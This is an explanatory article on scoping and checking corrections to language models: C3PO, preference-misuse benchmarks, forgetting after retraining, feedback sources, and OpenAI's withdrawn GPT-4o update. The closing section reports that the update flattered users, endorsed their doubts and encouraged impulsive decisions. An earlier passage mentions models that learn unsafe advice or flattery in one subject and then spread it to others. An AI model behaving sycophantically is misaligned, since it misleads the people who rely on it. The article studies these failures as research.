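Near-scope prompts are the hardest test because they resemble the instruction in wording or subject. A model that has learned to answer with code whenever it reads "Python" will still handle a question about the Haitian revolution correctly, so that question won't reveal the error.

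For each prompt, the researchers compared the corrected model's answer with the original model's. The result is 1 if only the new answer follows the instruction, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both or neither do. A program could decide this for 14 of the instructions, such as those about length. For the rest, GPT-4 gave a score between −1 and 1. The researchers then calculated:

in-scope score = average result on in-scope prompts

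out-of-scope score = average size of the result on the other prompts, ignoring its sign

overall score = (in-scope score + 1 − out-of-scope score) / 2

Ignoring the sign stops opposite changes from cancelling out. If four near-scope prompts give 1, −1, 0 and 0, the plain average is 0, but the out-of-scope score is 0.5. An unchanged model gets an overall score of 0.5, so a correction that scores lower is worse than leaving the model alone.

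### How C3PO limits a correction

Stephan and colleagues' own method is called Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, or C3PO. It turns the user's sentence into training data without asking the user for anything more:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the instruction might apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each. Out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.
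2. The model that needs correcting answers all the prompts.
3. The same model revises its in-scope answers to follow the instruction. Each revision forms a preference pair with the original answer.
4. Training minimises a combined loss.

loss = DPO loss on the in-scope pairs + λ₁ × ordinary loss on the out-of-scope answers + λ₂ × ordinary loss on the near-scope answers

The first term trains the model to prefer the revisions. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its old answers elsewhere.

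The researchers also worked out what the DPO term aims for. Let p be the probability that the original model writes a response, and q the probability that it writes the same response when asked to revise. At the optimum:

new probability is proportional to (q / p^(1−β))^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is q, so the model writes as if someone had shown it the instruction and asked for a revision. With β = 0.5, it is q²/p, which also penalises responses the model already favoured. Suppose two responses are equally likely as revisions, with q = 0.4, but their original probabilities were 0.1 and 0.4. The new model will write the first response four times as often as the second.

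### What the experiment found

The researchers tested 100 instructions on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the other half. The table gives averages, with standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.05.

| Method | In scope (higher is better) | Out of scope (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
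| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on the revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Same, plus the old answers outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the instruction in the prompt worked best where the instruction applied, but it also changed many answers where it didn't, even though the model was told to be selective. Compared with prompting, C3PO scored 0.11 worse where the instruction applied and 0.35 better where it didn't. DPO alone did worse than no correction. Where the instruction applied, DPO also followed it less often than C3PO did, so C3PO's extra terms seem to help the model follow the instruction as well as limit it to the right cases.

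When the researchers applied a stricter constraint, requiring the new model to match the old model's full next-token probabilities outside the instruction's scope, the new model followed the instruction much less often within that scope. They also trained a separate small add-on for each of two instructions and added the two together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model did about as well as models corrected for one instruction at a time.

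The out-of-scope score measures only whether answers changed in the way the instruction describes. If the Python correction had made the model worse at history, the score would not have shown it. The test prompts also came from the same categories as the training prompts. GPT-4 decided which prompts were in scope, but two users who ask for code without explanations may disagree about whether a request to fix a bug should get a sentence on the cause. A developer copying this design should have the person who gave the instruction sort a few dozen borderline prompts into in scope and out of scope.

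### Later work on scope

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores closely similar to Stephan and colleagues' to test assistants that store users' preferences. A user might like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not in a letter to a court clerk. The researchers combined ten user profiles, each with five preferences, with 39 formal writing tasks, and people decided which preferences suited each task. The table shows how often, as a percentage, four leading models of the time applied the preferences before and after the researchers told the models to leave out unsuitable ones.

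| Model | Unsuitable, before | Unsuitable, after | Suitable, before | Suitable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 12.8 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 21.5 | 87.3 | 86.6 |

One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Yoon and colleagues stress that the extra instruction didn't solve the problem. But for two models it removed most of the unsuitable preferences while lowering scores by only three or four points, a much better tradeoff than Stephan and colleagues got from prompting an older, smaller model. When a correction is in the prompt, adding a sentence about its limits is worth trying before any training.

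Asking a model where a correction applies is an unreliable way to test whether it will apply the correction only there. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked Gemma-4-31B whether each stored preference suited a task, and it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. But when they asked it to write the text, a judge gave the result 9.44 out of 10 for how much it reflected those same preferences.

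They traced much of the problem to a shift in the model's decision, which they measured as log(probability of "apply" / probability of "suppress"). If the model gives "suppress" 80% and "apply" 20%, the score is −1.4. If a request to write the answer then adds 2, the score becomes 0.6 and the model applies the preference. Suitable preferences get a similar boost, so the model can still tell them from unsuitable ones, but its cutoff is in the wrong place. Subtracting a constant from the score reduced the misuse with little loss of suitable preferences. Because a request to write the answer can change the decision, a good way to check a correction is to have the model write full answers to near-scope prompts and read them.

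Training can also spread a behaviour far beyond prompts that resemble the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies models that learn to give unsafe advice or flattery in one subject and then do so in others. It reports a regular relationship between how strongly a model shows the behaviour in the training subject and how strongly it shows it elsewhere. A correction with a strong effect therefore needs a wider search for side effects. Updating only the last three layers could preserve what the model learned without spreading the unsafe behaviour.

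### Damage to other abilities

A correction can have side effects unrelated to its subject, as when reducing one kind of formatting also removed others. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that after three models were fine-tuned on 9,600 factual questions with short answers, their median response length fell from 190 words to 20 on a general set of instructions and from 242 to 42 on mathematics problems. When asked to write a letter to a friend in lowercase letters, a fine-tuned model wrote one sentence and used capitals.

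The damage showed up mainly in tests that require a written answer, so a developer who runs only multiple-choice tests could miss it. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses shrank the most also tended to lose the most accuracy at following instructions (a rank correlation of 0.77). A quick first test is therefore to compare the length of the model's answers to a few hundred unrelated prompts before and after the correction, though answers can get worse without getting shorter.

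### How local fixes can add up to a worse model

A person who corrects a model one case at a time sees that each correction fixes its case, but not the errors it causes elsewhere. Suppose a classifier treats "terribly funny" in a film review as a complaint. Making the classifier ignore the word "terribly" fixes that review, but the word is good evidence of a complaint in many others. After 50 such corrections, the model may be right on every case the person looked at and still be worse overall.

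*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested this with 25 people who had studied or built machine-learning models. Each started with a classifier trained on 400 film reviews and judged 56 influential words, one at a time. For each word, the screen showed ten examples of its use and the classifier's F1 with and without it, measured on 100 other reviews. If the person called the word irrelevant, the software removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next word.

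Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used for the displayed scores, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that nobody had used during the session. The improvement people saw on the screen therefore didn't carry over to the unused reviews. The fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that the edits did harm.

The small set of reviews explains much of this. With 100 reviews, a score near 0.77 has a standard error of roughly four points, about as much as the apparent gain. Each time someone acts on a chance difference in the score, the classifier fits those 100 reviews a little more closely. But people relied more on their own sense of whether a word expressed an opinion than on the score. They removed 28 words on average, and the displayed score favoured removing only about half of those.

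The researchers then ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, classifiers and rules for choosing words. On average, the edits brought no reliable gain. They helped slightly when the classifier had 500 examples for training and feedback, and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. They also helped a little on film reviews and hurt on tweets and e-mails.

These results seem to contradict the newsgroup experiment, in which crowd workers improved a classifier by deleting words. The results probably differ because the experiments involved different kinds of words and different test data. "Posting" was an accident of how the newsgroup data was collected, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested on web pages where it was useless. Most influential words in a film review are real evidence, and Wu, Weld and Heer tested on reviews from the same source, where even an accidental pattern would have helped. Their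 results are therefore stronger evidence against routine tinkering than against removing a known false cue.

The remedy is to keep three sets of data: one for training, one to guide the edits, and one that the developer opens only at the end. It also helps to apply edits in batches and to undo each batch that doesn't improve results across the whole second set.

### Against the same hours of labelling

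The fourth check needs a second model, trained on newly labeled sentences instead of corrections. In ten hours, people can correct the word scores of 600 sentences at XMD's speed, or label about 255 new sentences at the 141 seconds each that Joshi and colleagues' crowd workers needed. The developer should divide the same group of people between the two tasks at random, include training time for both, and test both models on the same data.

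If the classifier was trained on film reviews and fails on restaurant reviews, 255 labelled restaurant reviews are a stronger baseline for detailed feedback than 255 more film reviews. Experiments that draw all the labels from the original source overstate the advantage of detailed feedback for a developer who can collect data where the fault occurs.

A comparison at a single budget can also mislead. In the hockey and baseball experiment, word edits lost their advantage once the classifier could use every word. In the simulations by Wu, Weld and Heer, word edits likewise did better only when data was scarce. Testing after two, five and ten hours would show whether labels are catching up with word edits. For a model that writes text, the comparison should also include a version that revises its answers without any feedback, since a second attempt alone often helps.

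### After the next round of training

Developers usually train a model more than once, and each new round can weaken an earlier correction. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one goal, then on a second, and measured performance on the first again. The table shows the percentage of preference pairs on which the trained model favoured the better response more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50 means no overall improvement. The harmlessness data in the last row came from a different collection with a much clearer signal.

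| First goal | Second goal | First goal, after its own training | First goal, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Harmlessness, clearer data | Helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 |

The average margin in favour of the helpful response fell by 68.8% in the first row and grew in the last. The order of training and the strength of the first signal both seem to matter, so a correction based on a few hundred subtle judgements is probably more at risk than one based on clear-cut cases.

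Bhandari and colleagues found that the two goals pushed the parameters in almost unrelated directions rather than opposite ones. A developer therefore can't predict the loss just by checking whether two goals conflict, and has to run the old tests again. The researchers scored fixed responses rather than new ones written by the models, so the effect on actual answers could be larger or smaller.

Corrections to single facts can also fade. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, changed facts by adjusting a model's parameters directly, then fine-tuned it on unrelated tasks. In one of the worst cases, with the older model GPT2-XL, the share of successful edits fell from 97% to 18%. In another case, with GPT-J, it fell from 99% to 98%. A change of behaviour might last longer than these edits to facts.

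*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides one encouraging counterexample. It reports that behaviour instilled during pretraining survived long fine-tuning on harmless material. Most people who correct a finished model can't intervene that early, but they can keep the feedback, mix it into the data for later rounds of training, and then repeat the checks.

### Who gave the feedback

The checks show whether a correction worked with the feedback researchers used, which often didn't come from people. Of the 15 studies surveyed by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, seven used participants the researchers had selected, three used crowd workers, four used simulated feedback, and one didn't report where its feedback came from. The next table covers the main experiments described so far.

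| Study | Who gave the feedback | How many people | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues, hockey and baseball | Users | 77 | F1 on other messages |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, newsgroups | Crowd workers | 10 in the first round, then five per classifier | Accuracy on web pages |
| Wu, Weld and Heer | People with machine-learning experience | 25 | F1 on unused film reviews |
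| Lee and colleagues, XMD | Existing annotations and a word list | None, plus two in a timing test | Accuracy on the training source and others |
| Joshi and colleagues | Existing annotations and word lists | None, plus 178 in a timing test | Accuracy and F1 on several sources, and false alarms by group |
| Marks and colleagues, SHIFT | The researchers | The research team | Accuracy on balanced biographies |
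| CH-Wang and colleagues | Annotators | 4 | People's choices between answers |
| Stephan and colleagues | The researchers and GPT-4 | The research team, for half the instructions | Changes inside and outside the scope |
| Ye and Benton | Claude Opus | None | Claude Opus's scores |
| Sahnan and colleagues, Co-FactChecker | GPT-4o-mini | None, plus five in a user trial | F1 of the verdicts |

Simulated feedback can show whether an update method works when the feedback is good. It is cheap, and researchers can give the same feedback to ten methods or repeat an experiment thousands of times. They have little reason to recruit people to test a method that fails even with perfect feedback.

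A test with simulated users can't show whether real people would notice the fault, understand the explanation or keep concentrating for an hour. Wu, Weld and Heer describe an earlier experiment in which real users' judgements of words helped a classifier less than ideal judgements did. Some methods that used the real users' judgements did worse than methods that ignored them. A developer can test for this problem by making a tenth of the simulated answers wrong, then a fifth, and measuring how fast the gain disappears. Real mistakes are less random than these simulated ones, since people tend to misunderstand the same things.

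The source of the simulated answers can also hide the problem. In one study in the survey, an algorithm chose the 20% of words to count as relevant. An algorithm that picks words because they predict the label could mark "Posting" as relevant as readily as "church". When one model both gives the feedback and grades the result, as Claude Opus did for Ye and Benton, its quirks can raise the score. Likewise, GPT-4 wrote many of Stephan and colleagues' prompts and graded most of the answers. A different model, or preferably a few people, should do the final grading.

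### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Real feedback from very many people can mislead developers too. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

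OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how such a signal can change the outcome. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63 if ratings count for 10% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64 if they count for 40%.

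The update added the ratings and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed only the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

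Before release, the update generally did well in automatic evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, and in an A/B test with a small share of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

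The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had used as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both, so the test was likely to favour this kind of over-optimisation. A useful test would have measured something the ratings didn't, such as whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong.

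OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and the next day began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
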